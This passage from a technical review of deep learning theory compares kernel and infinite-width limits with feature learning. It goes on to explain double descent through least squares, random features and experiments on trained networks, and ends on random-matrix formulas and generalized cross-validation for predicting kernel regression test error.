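In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment close to this example, with 1,000 input dimensions, 2,000 noisy training examples, a hidden layer of 1,500 units, and a target that depended mainly on one direction. The lazy solution had a test error of 0.319. SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 had a higher error, 0.369, and left the kernel's spectrum (its set of eigenvalues) essentially unchanged. With a learning rate of 22, SGD reached 0.238, and one eigenvalue separated from the rest, with an eigenvector aligned with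 the target. Adam reached 0.211. With the same architecture and kind of data throughout, the network had a lower test error than the lazy solution only when the kernel changed.

### Why kernels still do well on images

If kernels are so inefficient, it is odd that they come within a few points of networks on CIFAR-10. Ghorbani and colleagues explain this by the structure of images. Suppose the target depends on $d_0$ directions, and the inputs have $r^2$ times as much variance along each of those as along the others. The kernel then behaves as if the number of dimensions were

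$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max(d_0,\; d/r^2)$$

With $d = 1{,}024$ and $d_0 = 16$, a variance ratio of 64 reduces the effective dimension to 16. Learning the quadratic part of the target then takes on the order of 256 examples instead of about a million. In simulations with these dimensions and a range of variance ratios, the kernel's error curves nearly coincided once the number of examples was rescaled by the effective dimension, as the theory predicts. The network's error also rose somewhat as the inputs became more evenly spread, which the researchers could not explain.

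In photographs, broad shapes account for most of the variation between images and for most of what determines the label. Noise in the fine detail should therefore make the inputs vary more evenly and hurt kernels more than networks. Ghorbani and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing, by adding such noise to both training and test images. A network with 4,096 hidden units and its kernel started out about equally accurate, but the kernel's accuracy fell much faster as noise was added. Replacing the broad shapes with noise, so that only fine detail could identify the object, had a similar effect on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The theory predicted only the direction of these effects, but it explained in one framework why kernels do well on some tasks and badly on others.

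### Slower improvement with more data

Vyas and colleagues argued that kernels and networks are better compared by how fast they improve with more data than by their accuracy at one dataset size, because the ranking can change with the dataset size or the settings. They assumed that test error falls as $m^{-\beta}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, and estimated the exponent $\beta$.

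Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in computer-generated images similar to those in CIFAR-10. They used the scaling from the NTK proofs and trained the network, its own initial kernel and the infinite-width kernel with the same optimizer, so that all three would have to agree at infinite width. Error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.307 for the network, 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel and 0.185 for the initial kernel. At those rates, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for the network, 26 times for the infinite-width kernel and 42 times for the initial kernel.

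The difference survived every ordinary change they tried:

| Change to the network's training | Network's exponent |
| --- | --- |
| Width 16 instead of 64 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 instead of 64 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping | 0.292 |

The infinite-width kernel's exponent was 0.219 without early stopping and 0.213 in all the other comparisons.

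The exponent was still too small when the kernel came from a trained network. It was 0.103 for a network trained on 16,000 images and 0.097 for one trained on a larger sample, although the second kernel was more accurate. The kernel kept improving as the network saw more data, up to about a million images, so a kernel frozen at any one point misses the later improvement.

Some theorists have proposed corrections that let the kernel change but keep the higher-order terms of the network's expansion fixed. Vyas and colleagues found that those terms change significantly too, and that fixing them at their initial values does not reproduce the network's performance.

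They also tested how accuracy changes as a network gets wider. If the infinite-width limit is less accurate than an ordinary network, then widening the network must eventually reduce its accuracy. With 4,000 training images, accuracy improved at first and then declined towards the kernel's level as the width approached 1,024. The decline was clearer on a second task, deciding whether photographed house-number digits were odd or even, where they used 1,000 images and widths up to 4,096. In these experiments, the infinite-width theory was right about the accuracy that very wide networks approach, which was lower than that of narrower networks.

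These results cover two binary image tasks and two convolutional architectures, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that they hold everywhere. But the same gap appeared under so many settings that it is hard to attribute to bad tuning.

### Two infinite limits compared directly

Most of these experiments compare an infinite-width kernel with a finite network, so they mix the effect of width with the effect of feature learning. Yang and Hu (2021) separated the two effects in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* by comparing different infinite-width limits. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a limit either learns features or trains as a kernel method, but not both. Their analysis also produced the scaling rules of maximal-update parameterization.

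The first test used Word2Vec, a method that learns a vector for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. Adding and subtracting good vectors can solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?" In the kernel limit, the vectors stay essentially at their random initial values, so they carry no information about meaning. Vectors trained in the feature-learning limit did change, and they solved many of the analogies.

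The second test was few-shot learning on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The model first trains on some characters and must then recognize new ones from very few examples. The feature-learning limit again did better than the kernel limit. In both tests, finite networks approached the feature-learning limit as Yang and Hu widened them.

Yang and Hu's result is the clearest evidence that infinite width does not itself cause the kernel's failures. Their choice of tasks favoured this result, since both tasks depend on learning a representation that is useful later, and a kernel could hardly have succeeded at word vectors. They also had to use shallow networks with linear activation functions to make the feature-learning limit computable.

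### Sernau's dissent

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that the lack of feature learning is not a sufficient explanation for the weakness of kernels, and that the optimizer is at least partly to blame. The argument starts from the fact that an infinitely wide layer already contains every feature it could learn. Write the model as an average over hidden units with parameters $\omega$:

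$$f(x) = \int \rho(\omega)\, g_\omega(x)\, M(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $g_\omega(x)$ is the output of a unit, $M(\omega)$ is its output weight and $\rho$ is the density of units. Feature learning changes $\rho$ by moving units. If $\rho$ is smooth and positive everywhere, adjusting $M$ without moving the units can produce the same change in $f$. On this view, the output layer can have the same effect as training features by giving more weight to the useful ones.

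Sernau then derived a kernel that imitates Adam, because the usual derivation assumes plain gradient descent. The experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on web text for 40,000 steps. Sernau replaced its fully connected blocks with several alternatives of the same width. The standard kernel did worse than a block with frozen features. Neither could learn features, so something else must have caused the gap. The Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen block across a range of widths.

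This is good evidence that the optimizer matters, but the Adam-like kernel matched a network with frozen features, and Sernau left for future work whether it would match the fully trained network at large enough widths. The theorem also covers only which functions the output layer can represent, not how many examples it needs to find them. In the example with one hidden direction, an infinitely wide frozen layer already contains units that point along $u$, yet kernel regression needs far more data than a network.

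The optimizer also can't explain the results on images. Arora and colleagues trained their networks with plain SGD, and Vyas and colleagues used the same optimizer for networks and kernels. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, Adam gave the lowest error, but it also changed the kernel's spectrum substantially. Adam may well help partly because it makes feature learning easier.

### What the failures leave standing

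More recent work mostly supports the feature-learning explanation. Simon and colleagues write that linearized networks often overestimate how much data a task requires, and that it is now widely accepted that infinitely wide networks can learn features. They also cite several proofs since 2022 that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernels when the target depends on a few hidden directions. It is less clear what replaces the kernel theory, because each solvable nonlinear model covers only some of the behaviour and nobody has unified them.

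Kernel regression is still used as a tool. *Kernel Reboot* (Mallak, Maalouf and colleagues, 2026) applied it to neural fields, small networks that store a picture by mapping each pixel's position to its colour. Given every pixel of a flower photograph, the infinite-width kernel reproduced it almost perfectly. When part of the photograph was removed, the kernel scored slightly better on the missing pixels than a network trained for 1,000 steps (12.1 decibels against 9.0), but it filled the hole with a blur, while the network produced something like flowers.

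All the experiments are consistent with the theorem about infinite width, and the widening tests support it. Kernels also remain a reasonable model of fully connected networks on ordinary images, and linearization can describe some fine-tuning, where the network starts with useful features. The claim that failed is the broader one that a kernel computed before training explains how well ordinary networks generalize. Theorists can still accurately calculate the kernel's own test error, and linearized models reproduce several puzzling behaviors of real networks, including double descent.

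## Double descent derived from random features and tested on trained networks

In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero, and then falls again. The textbook advice to stop before a model is large enough to fit the noise in its training data is based on the assumption that test error keeps rising beyond that size. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, named the pattern and found it in random-features models, small neural networks and forests of decision trees. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces the peak to papers from 1989 and 1990.

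Theorists can calculate the whole double descent curve for linear regression and for random-features models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only the output weights. Neither kind of model learns features, so the calculated curve may not describe networks that do.

### Why least squares has a peak

Take $n$ training examples ($n$ is not a width here), each with $p$ inputs drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The label is $w\cdot x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. When $p<n$, the least-squares estimate of $w$ is wrong only because of the noise, and the resulting squared error on a new input averages

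$$\sigma^2\sum_{i=1}^{p}\frac{1}{\lambda_i}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs with one row per example. A small eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the training inputs hardly vary. Dividing by it turns a little label noise into a large error in the weights.

Random matrix theory describes these eigenvalues when $n$ and $p$ are both large. With $g=p/n$, the values $\lambda_i/n$ spread between $(1-\sqrt{g})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{g})^2$. The lower edge is about 0.09 at $g=0.5$, 0.003 at $g=0.9$ and zero at $g=1$. Adding up the inverses gives

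$$\text{noise error}=\begin{cases}\sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g<1\\[2ex] \sigma^2\,\dfrac{1}{g-1} & g>1\end{cases}$$

Above the threshold, many choices of weights fit the data exactly. The formula describes the smallest such weights, which gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero. In this regime, exactly $p-n$ of the eigenvalues are zero. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the corresponding directions a frozen subspace because training never moves the weights along them, so it never fits noise there. The other eigenvalues move away from zero again as $p$ grows. But the fit also misses the part of $w$ in the frozen directions, which on average accounts for a fraction $1-1/g$ of the squared length of $w$.

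For $n=100$ the numbers are:

| Inputs $p$ | Ratio $g$ | Noise error, in units of $\sigma^2$ | Share of the signal missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 90 | 0.9 | 9 | 0% |
| 110 | 1.1 | 10 | 9% |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.11 | 90% |

Suppose the squared length of $w$ is $5\sigma^2$. The total error is then $\sigma^2$ with 50 inputs, about $10.5\sigma^2$ with 110, $3.5\sigma^2$ with 200 and $4.6\sigma^2$ with 1,000. As more inputs are added, it keeps rising towards $5\sigma^2$, the error of a model that always predicts zero. The error does descend a second time, but it stays well above that of the 50-input model. For large models to have lower error than small ones, their extra parameters must help to fit the signal. In linear regression, theorists have to build this into the setup, for example by hiding some relevant inputs from the smaller models.

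### What random features add

Mei and Montanari (2020), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, obtained the full curve without any such arrangement. Their model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\,\phi(\theta_i\cdot x/\sqrt{d})$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs and the vectors $\theta_i$ are random and frozen. They fit the output weights $a_i$ by ridge regression, which adds a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, on the squared size of the weights. The number of features $N$ can grow while the task stays the same, whereas in linear regression a larger model also means more inputs. Mei and Montanari derived the exact test error in the limit where $N$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. It closely matched simulations with three times as many examples as inputs.

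As the penalty goes to zero, the test error diverges at $N=n$ even if the labels contain no noise, because the features cannot reproduce the target exactly and the part they miss acts like noise. As $N$ grows past $n$, the error falls steadily, and it is lowest when $N$ is far larger than $n$. If the labels are clean enough, the best penalty for such a large model is vanishingly small.

A very wide model doesn't need an explicit ridge penalty because the activation function effectively adds one. For high-dimensional inputs, the nonlinear part of the features is nearly unrelated across examples. It therefore adds about the same amount to every diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and little elsewhere, much as a ridge penalty does. Mei and Montanari call this self-induced regularization.

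As in linear regression, the peak comes from small eigenvalues. Chen and Schaeffer (2021), in *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices*, fitted 100 examples with up to 500 random features. The test error and the condition number of the feature matrix both peaked at 100 features. However, the peak's location depends on the number of output weights, which can differ from the number of features. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney (2020), in *A Random Matrix Analysis of Random Fourier Features*, proved that when each feature is a cosine and sine pair, the peak falls at half as many features as examples ($N=n/2$), because each pair has two output weights.

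Applied to ordinary networks, this theory suggests five predictions:

- Test error peaks where the number of trained weights equals the number of values to fit, which is the number of examples times the number of outputs.
- Label noise raises the peak, though some of it can remain on clean data.
- The right amount of regularization removes the peak. With the best $\lambda$ for each $N$, Mei and Montanari's curve falls all the way.
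- Averaging several networks with different random starting weights shrinks the peak, because part of the error comes from the random draw.
- A further peak can appear. If the activation function is close to linear, the features are mostly mixtures of the $d$ inputs, and regression on them has its own threshold at $n=d$.

### Where the peak falls when every layer learns

Advani and Saxe tested whether the gap between early and late test error peaks where the number of trained weights equals the number of training examples. They used 300 examples with 15 inputs and noisy labels from a "teacher" network. With the first layer frozen, each hidden unit has one trained weight, and the gap peaked near 300 hidden units. With both layers trained, each unit has 16 weights, and the gap peaked at about 19 units, as predicted without any fitted constant.

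The height of the peak was not the same in networks with both layers trained. With a frozen first layer, the test error at the peak appeared to grow without limit as training went on, but with both layers trained it levelled off, though still far above the error at other sizes. The error in the second descent also did not fall below the first minimum. After long training, the best network had about 60 hidden units with a frozen first layer and about five with both layers trained. The labels had as much noise as signal, whereas Mei and Montanari's result in favor of huge models without a penalty requires cleaner data.

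Advani and Saxe also report a match on MNIST, where they trained networks to distinguish sevens from nines using 1,024 images. This evidence is weaker because the experiment can hardly test the location of the peak. With 784 input pixels and both layers trained, a network reaches 1,024 weights between one and two hidden units.

Belkin and colleagues used larger tasks. With random features and 10,000 digits, the error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model had no predictive ability. They then trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits in ten classes. The rule predicts a peak at 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, and they observed it there. However, they changed the training procedure at this threshold. Below it, they started each network from the weights of a smaller trained one and gradually reduced the learning rate, and above it they did neither.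 When they used random starting weights at every size, the results varied more, but the double descent was still clear.

In deeper networks, the number of parameters alone does not predict where test error peaks. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained residual networks, five-layer convolutional networks and translation models at many widths. Test error peaked around the size at which training error came close to zero. Label noise, data augmentation and additional training examples all moved the peak to larger networks, and longer training moved it to smaller ones.

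Training time can shift the peak very far. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and ten classes, the rule puts the peak at 500,000 parameters. A standard ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, has about 11 million. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained such networks on partly wrong labels, the test error fell, rose to a peak and fell again within a single run. Partway through that run, the peak was at a network more than 20 times the predicted size. For augmentation, they could predict the direction of the shift but not its size.

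To cover all these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues replaced the parameter count with effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure still reaches nearly zero training error on average. They expect unusual behavior when this number is close to the actual number of training examples. Unlike Rademacher complexity, it depends on the true labels and the training procedure, so it can reflect shifts in the peak caused by label noise and training time. But measuring it requires training networks, so theorists can no longer calculate the peak's location in advance. Nakkiran and colleagues also chose the cutoff for "nearly zero" by rule of thumb, and they have no formula for the width of the range where they expect unusual behavior.

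The predicted shape of the curve carried over to networks that learn features, with test error highest where a network can only just fit its training set. This is a real prediction, because the definition of that threshold doesn't imply that test error peaks there. The peak's exact location and infinite height seem to need frozen features, or at least a small network trained for a very long time.

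### Noise, training time and extra data

Label noise raised the peak wherever Nakkiran and colleagues added it. In theory, the noise's contribution is proportional to its variance, and Advani and Saxe found roughly that in simulations with a frozen first layer. The deep-network experiments confirm that noise raises the peak, but not that its contribution is proportional to its variance.

Trained networks don't always show a peak on clean data. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the original labels showed a plateau instead, while networks trained on CIFAR-100 and on language translation showed a peak without any added noise. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this peak to a mismatch between the model and the task, which is consistent with the noiseless peak in the random-features theory. But the theory doesn't predict whether a given clean dataset will produce one. The optimizer also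 matters, since five-layer networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images without augmentation showed a peak with Adam but not with SGD.

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. Some peaks may go unnoticed because finding them can require testing many closely spaced model sizes, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out. Belkin and colleagues suggest that this is why researchers long overlooked double descent.

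Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, calculated how the test error of a random-features model changes throughout training. They found that the peak at the threshold develops only after some time, following a dip in the error. For some settings, the error of a single model also falls, rises and falls again during training, forming a long bump rather than a spike, much as in the deep networks. Feature learning is therefore not needed to produce this behavior.

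Nakkiran and colleagues saw epochwise double descent only in settings with label noise, whereas the peak in model size sometimes appeared without noise. This fits poorly with the idea that effective model complexity explains both, since longer training and a larger network both raise it. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) notes a similar tension. It also describes two changes to training that each remove epochwise double descent, one of which generalizes at least as well as standard training.

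The theory also predicts that more data can make a model worse. In least squares with 100 inputs, raising the number of examples from 50 to 90 recovers more of the signal but increases the noise error from $\sigma^2$ to $9\sigma^2$, because the model is then close to its threshold. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in a German-to-English translation model, where 18,000 training samples gave a worse result than 4,000 at some model sizes. In image networks near the threshold, four times as much data did not help. Away from the threshold, more data still helped.

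There is less evidence for the extra peak. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) connects it to how nonlinear the activation function is, and Bodin and Macris also obtain it in their calculations. None of the image experiments described above reported one. The error of some very wide image classifiers does rise again when the labels are noisy, but this happens at the largest widths, where the random-features curve without a penalty keeps falling.

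### Regularization and averaging

Ridge regression removes the peak by limiting how much the small eigenvalues can amplify the noise. Stopping early has a similar effect. Advani and Saxe showed that in linear regression, after training for a time $t$ (in suitable units), the noise error along direction $i$ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_i}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_i t}\right)^2$$

The directions with the smallest eigenvalues eventually cause the most damage, but they are also learned most slowly, so stopping training early enough prevents most of that damage.

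This prediction held up well. In Advani and Saxe's simulations with the best stopping time, larger networks always did better, up to 34,430 hidden units for 300 examples. Nakkiran and colleagues found that early stopping usually removed the peak in deep networks. The exception was a residual network on clean CIFAR-100 images, whose test error still peaked as model size grew, even at the best stopping time. Regularization also has to be strong enough to remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues' convolutional networks trained with weight decay still showed one when 20% of the labels were wrong.

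The most detailed test of averaging is in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019), where Geiger, Jacot and colleagues trained five-layer networks to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images reduced to ten numbers each. The error of a single network peaked at the threshold and then declined slowly. When they averaged the outputs of 20 networks with different starting weights, the error beyond the threshold was almost flat. Most of the second descent in this experiment therefore came from shrinking random variation between networks. Very close to the threshold, networks vary so much that averaging no longer helps.

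Geiger and colleagues repeated the test with convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where the threshold was at about 24 to 28 filters per layer. Single networks with 40 to 64 filters reached 67% to 72% accuracy, and the average of 20 such networks reached 80.5% to 80.7%. The widest single networks, with up to 2,048 filters, reached about 77.5%. If the medium-sized networks did worse only because of random variation, averaging should have brought them up to the level of the widest ones, but not three points above it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the kernel's change during training gives finite networks an advantage, which fits with the evidence for feature learning.

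### The exponents beyond the peak

Geiger and colleagues also predicted how fast the random variation should shrink. If $N$ now stands for the total number of parameters in a network of fixed depth, $N$ grows as the square of the width. The initial kernel varies randomly by about one over the square root of the width, or $N^{-1/4}$, and the trained outputs should vary by that much too. Small shifts of the boundary between two classes raise the error in proportion to their square if the average network's boundary is close to the best one. The extra test error due to random variation should therefore fall as $N^{-1/2}$.

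Their measurements roughly agree. When they left the exponents free, the extra error fell as $N^{-0.42}$ instead of $N^{-1/2}$, and it grew as the boundary shift to the power 2.5 instead of 2. With the exponents fixed at the predicted values, they needed a correction to fit the extra error:

$$7.6\,N^{-1/2}-59\,N^{-3/4}$$

For a network with 16,000 parameters, the correction cancels about 70% of the leading term. The data are therefore compatible with an exponent of one half but don't determine it precisely. The derivation also assumes the lazy regime and uses plausible scaling arguments rather than a proof.

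Geiger and colleagues give a separate argument for the peak itself. They call the threshold $N^*$ a jamming transition, after the point at which packed particles lock into place. They trained with the hinge loss, which reaches zero once the network's output on every example is on the correct side by a fixed margin. A network just past the threshold can separate the classes only by a tiny margin relative to the size of its output, so it has to scale up the output to reach the fixed margin. If the achievable relative margin grows in proportion to $N-N^*$, the size of the output must scale as $1/(N-N^*)$.

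The measured output followed this law, although Geiger and colleagues adjusted $N^*$ to get a straight line on the plot. Shorter training weakened the divergence. Geiger and colleagues argue that with this loss the peak does not have to be where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, which agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that the threshold depends on how a network is trained.

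### Large models and rival explanations

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggests that regularization, including early stopping, may be the reason. It also questions whether parameter count is a good measure of complexity for nonlinear models. Advani and Saxe's analysis offers a simpler explanation for models that use each training example only once, since they cannot overfit by revisiting examples. The translation models that did show a peak were trained on small datasets for many passes.

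Other recent work questions whether double descent is special to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in both a ResNet-18 and a linear model. The paper argues that larger models in the second descent fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, meaning they can be specified with a shorter description, and that modern generalization bounds based on compressibility can therefore track the curve too. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also uses compression to study double descent, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) extends the study of double descent to models that generate data by gradually removing noise.

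These explanations need not conflict with the random-features theory. A model with small weights can also be easy to compress, and Belkin and colleagues had already proposed that larger models do better because they can fit the same data with a smoother function. But several of these accounts predict a peak in the right place, so finding one is poor evidence for any single account. The exponents and the effect of averaging are more specific tests, and on CIFAR-10 the averaged networks did better than random variation alone can explain.

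## Test error calculated from real data with random-matrix formulas

Mei and Montanari could calculate an exact error curve partly because they assumed that inputs vary equally in every direction, which is not true of photographs. A more general formula gives the average test error of kernel regression on real data, using the kernel's eigenvalues on that data and a breakdown of the target into the kernel's eigenfunctions.

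### From eigenvalues to test error

Kernel regression amounts to linear regression on a long, possibly infinite, list of features of each input. Principal component analysis of these features yields a set of directions, or modes. Mode $i$ has an eigenvalue $e_i$, which is the average squared size of the features along that direction. It also has an eigenfunction $\phi_i(x)$, which is the position of input $x$ along the direction, rescaled so that its mean square is one. The target is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions,

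$$f(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

and $v_i^2$ is the target's power in mode $i$.

Take $n$ training examples (again not a width) and a ridge penalty of strength $\delta$. The first step is to solve for a positive threshold $k$:

$$\sum_i \frac{e_i}{e_i+k}+\frac{\delta}{k}=n$$

Each mode then has a learnability

$$L_i=\frac{e_i}{e_i+k}$$

which is the fraction of $v_i$ that the regression recovers on average. A mode with an eigenvalue of $9k$ has a learnability of 0.9, and a mode with an eigenvalue of $k/9$ has one of 0.1. More examples lower the threshold, so modes with large eigenvalues come first and the others follow. If the labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error on new labels is

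$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left[\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\,v_i^2+\sigma^2\right]$$

The bracket contains the part of the target that the regression misses on average, plus the noise in the test labels. The overfitting factor multiplies the bracket to account for the additional error from the random choice of training set.

Random-matrix theory explains the threshold. In a finite sample, the features' measured variances differ from their true variances, and these differences stay large when there are far more features than examples. Their average effect is that ridge regression on $n$ examples with a penalty of $\delta/n$ per example gives nearly the same result as ridge regression on unlimited data with the larger penalty $k$.

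Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived the same formula using a conservation law. They proved that without a ridge penalty, the learnabilities of any complete set of orthogonal targets add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples, for any kernel and training set. Each new example therefore adds one unit of learnability to be divided among the targets, and a kernel that is better at some targets must be worse at others.

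The conservation law is exact, but the error formula is an approximation. Its derivations treat the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, which is false for real data, so only experiments can show whether the formula is accurate there.

### A worked example

Suppose that there are 100 modes with the same eigenvalue $e$, and 50 training examples without a penalty. The learnabilities must add up to 50, so each is 0.5 and $k=e$. The sum of their squares is 25, and the overfitting factor is $50/(50-25)=2$. If $P$ is the target's total power, the error is

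$$E=2\left[0.25\,P+\sigma^2\right]=0.5\,P+2\sigma^2$$

Half of the target's power remains as error, and noise contributes twice, because the test labels contain it and the model also fitted it in training. The factor is infinite at 100 examples, the interpolation threshold, which produces the peak in test error.

A ridge penalty reduces the modes' total learnability. With 50 examples and $\delta=75e$, the threshold rises to $3e$ and each mode's learnability falls to 0.25, so the total falls from 50 to 25. The overfitting factor drops to about 1.14, and the error becomes $0.64\,P+1.14\sigma^2$. If signal and noise are equally strong, the penalty lowers the error from $2.5\sigma^2$ to about $1.8\sigma^2$.

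With unequal eigenvalues, the formula also predicts that a few examples can be worse than none. The error on a mode rises from the very first example if

$$e_i<\frac{\sum_j e_j^2}{2\left(\sum_j e_j+\delta\right)}$$

because the regression attributes that mode's signal to modes with larger eigenvalues. This differs from double descent, since there is no initial fall and no need for a sharp cutoff in the eigenvalues. Earlier experiments had already shown such curves, and Simon, Dickens and colleagues confirmed the condition in new ones.

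The conservation law also limits what fully connected networks in the lazy regime can learn. A classic hard problem is parity, which asks whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. With 21 bits, the kernel of such a network needs at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible inputs, to reduce the error to a quarter of the target's power.

### Tests with known eigenvalues

In *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) derived the formula with methods from statistical physics and tested it on images. They calculated the kernel's eigenvalues and eigenfunctions numerically on the dataset, then used the labels to find the target's coefficients. They fitted no constants to the measured errors. But because they drew training and test images from the same labelled pool, the calculation already used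 the test labels. It is therefore a good check of the formula, but this method can't forecast the error on a new task.

Canatar and colleagues first tested the formula with the NTK of a network with one hidden layer on two MNIST tasks, telling zeros from ones and eights from nines. The predicted error curves closely followed the measured ones, and the error fell faster on zeros and ones. The target's coefficients explain this difference, since the eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks. The easier task has more of its power in the modes with large eigenvalues, a property they call task-model alignment. The formula also held for a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When they added label noise, it correctly predicted a peak in the error as the number of examples grew.

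They also trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on synthetic data with 25 input dimensions. Its error followed the prediction up to a certain number of examples and then deviated from it, which they attributed to the network's finite width.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues tested narrower networks, with four hidden layers of 500 units, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and on three synthetic problems. For the images, they estimated the eigenvalues and coefficients from roughly 10,000 labelled training images and measured the error on separate test images. The predictions agreed well with both kernel regression and the trained networks, and in one experiment they still agreed well at a width of 20. These networks were fully connected, the type that kernels describe reasonably well on ordinary images. The evidence for the agreement is that the predicted and measured curves lie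 close together, and the paper gives no overall figure for the gap between them.

The same paper applies the formula to the deep bootstrap, a pattern in which test error after a given number of training steps hardly depends on the size of the training set until the network starts to fit that set completely. A weaker ridge penalty has much the same effect as longer training, so the researchers varied the penalty in kernel regression on MNIST. The formula correctly predicted where the curves for different training sets separate. These curves look very similar to those of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, but nobody calculated the network's curves with the formula.

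### Predicting test error from training error

Earlier tests needed the kernel's true eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate when there are many more features than examples. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, avoided this by using generalized cross-validation (GCV), a method that Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978. According to the random-matrix formula, training error and test error have a fixed ratio that does not depend on the target:

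$$E_{\text{train}}=\left(\frac{\delta}{nk}\right)^2 E$$

In the worked example with a penalty, the test error is four times the training error. One can also estimate $k$ from the training inputs alone. If $\hat e_i$ are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training set, divided by $n$, and $\lambda=\delta/n$, then

$$\text{GCV}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\hat e_i}\right)^{-2}E_{\text{train}}$$

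GCV uses the kernel matrix, the training labels and the penalty, but no test data. It estimates the error of an already fitted model on new images, and does not predict the error of a model trained on a larger set.

Wei and colleagues proved that GCV approaches the true error wherever a certain random-matrix law holds. They could not check the law directly on real data, but they found that quantities they could measure had the relationship it implies. They then tested GCV on residual networks of 18 to 101 layers, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They linearized each network at its current weights, as Malladi and colleagues did with language models, and ran kernel regression on a new image dataset. Across many training-set sizes and penalties, more than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured squared error, in both absolute and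 relative terms. The predictions were slightly less accurate when the penalty was very weak.

They also compared GCV with two more traditional approaches. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured error.

| Network and dataset | GCV | Eigenvalues only | Size of the fitted weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, untrained, Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained, CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
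| ResNet-34, pretrained, CIFAR-100 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained, Flowers-102 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained, Food-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The eigenvalue-based method did worse than GCV, even though Wei and colleagues fitted two of its constants to the measured errors and GCV had no fitted constants. Many generalization bounds depend on the size of the fitted weights, but its relationship to the error was the reverse of what such bounds would suggest, since the weights grew with more data while the error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter had found much the same for deep networks.

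In the same analysis, pretraining helps because it puts more of the target's power in the modes with large eigenvalues. This better alignment more than made up for the eigenvalues falling off more slowly in the pretrained networks, which by itself would make learning harder. The slower fall-off is unexpected, since pretraining might be thought to reduce images to a few important features, which would make the eigenvalues fall off quickly. On CIFAR-100, the squared error of the ResNet-34's kernel fell with the number of examples with an exponent of 0.014 for the untrained network and 0.124 for the pretrained one. Ten times as much data would therefore cut the error by about 3% without pretraining and 25% with it. Estimates from the eigenvalues and the alignment together came close to both exponents, at 0.016 and 0.128.

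These results come close to practical use, since kernel regression on the pretrained ResNet-34 misclassified 19.0% of CIFAR-100 test images, against 15.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. However, computing the kernel requires a network that has already been pretrained. GCV takes the network's features as given and predicts how well a linear model can use them for a new task, but it doesn't predict which features training will produce.

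### Learning curves from raw data statistics

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, removed the need to compute a kernel matrix. Their prediction uses only the covariance matrix of the data, the mathematical form of the kernel, and a breakdown of the target into polynomials.

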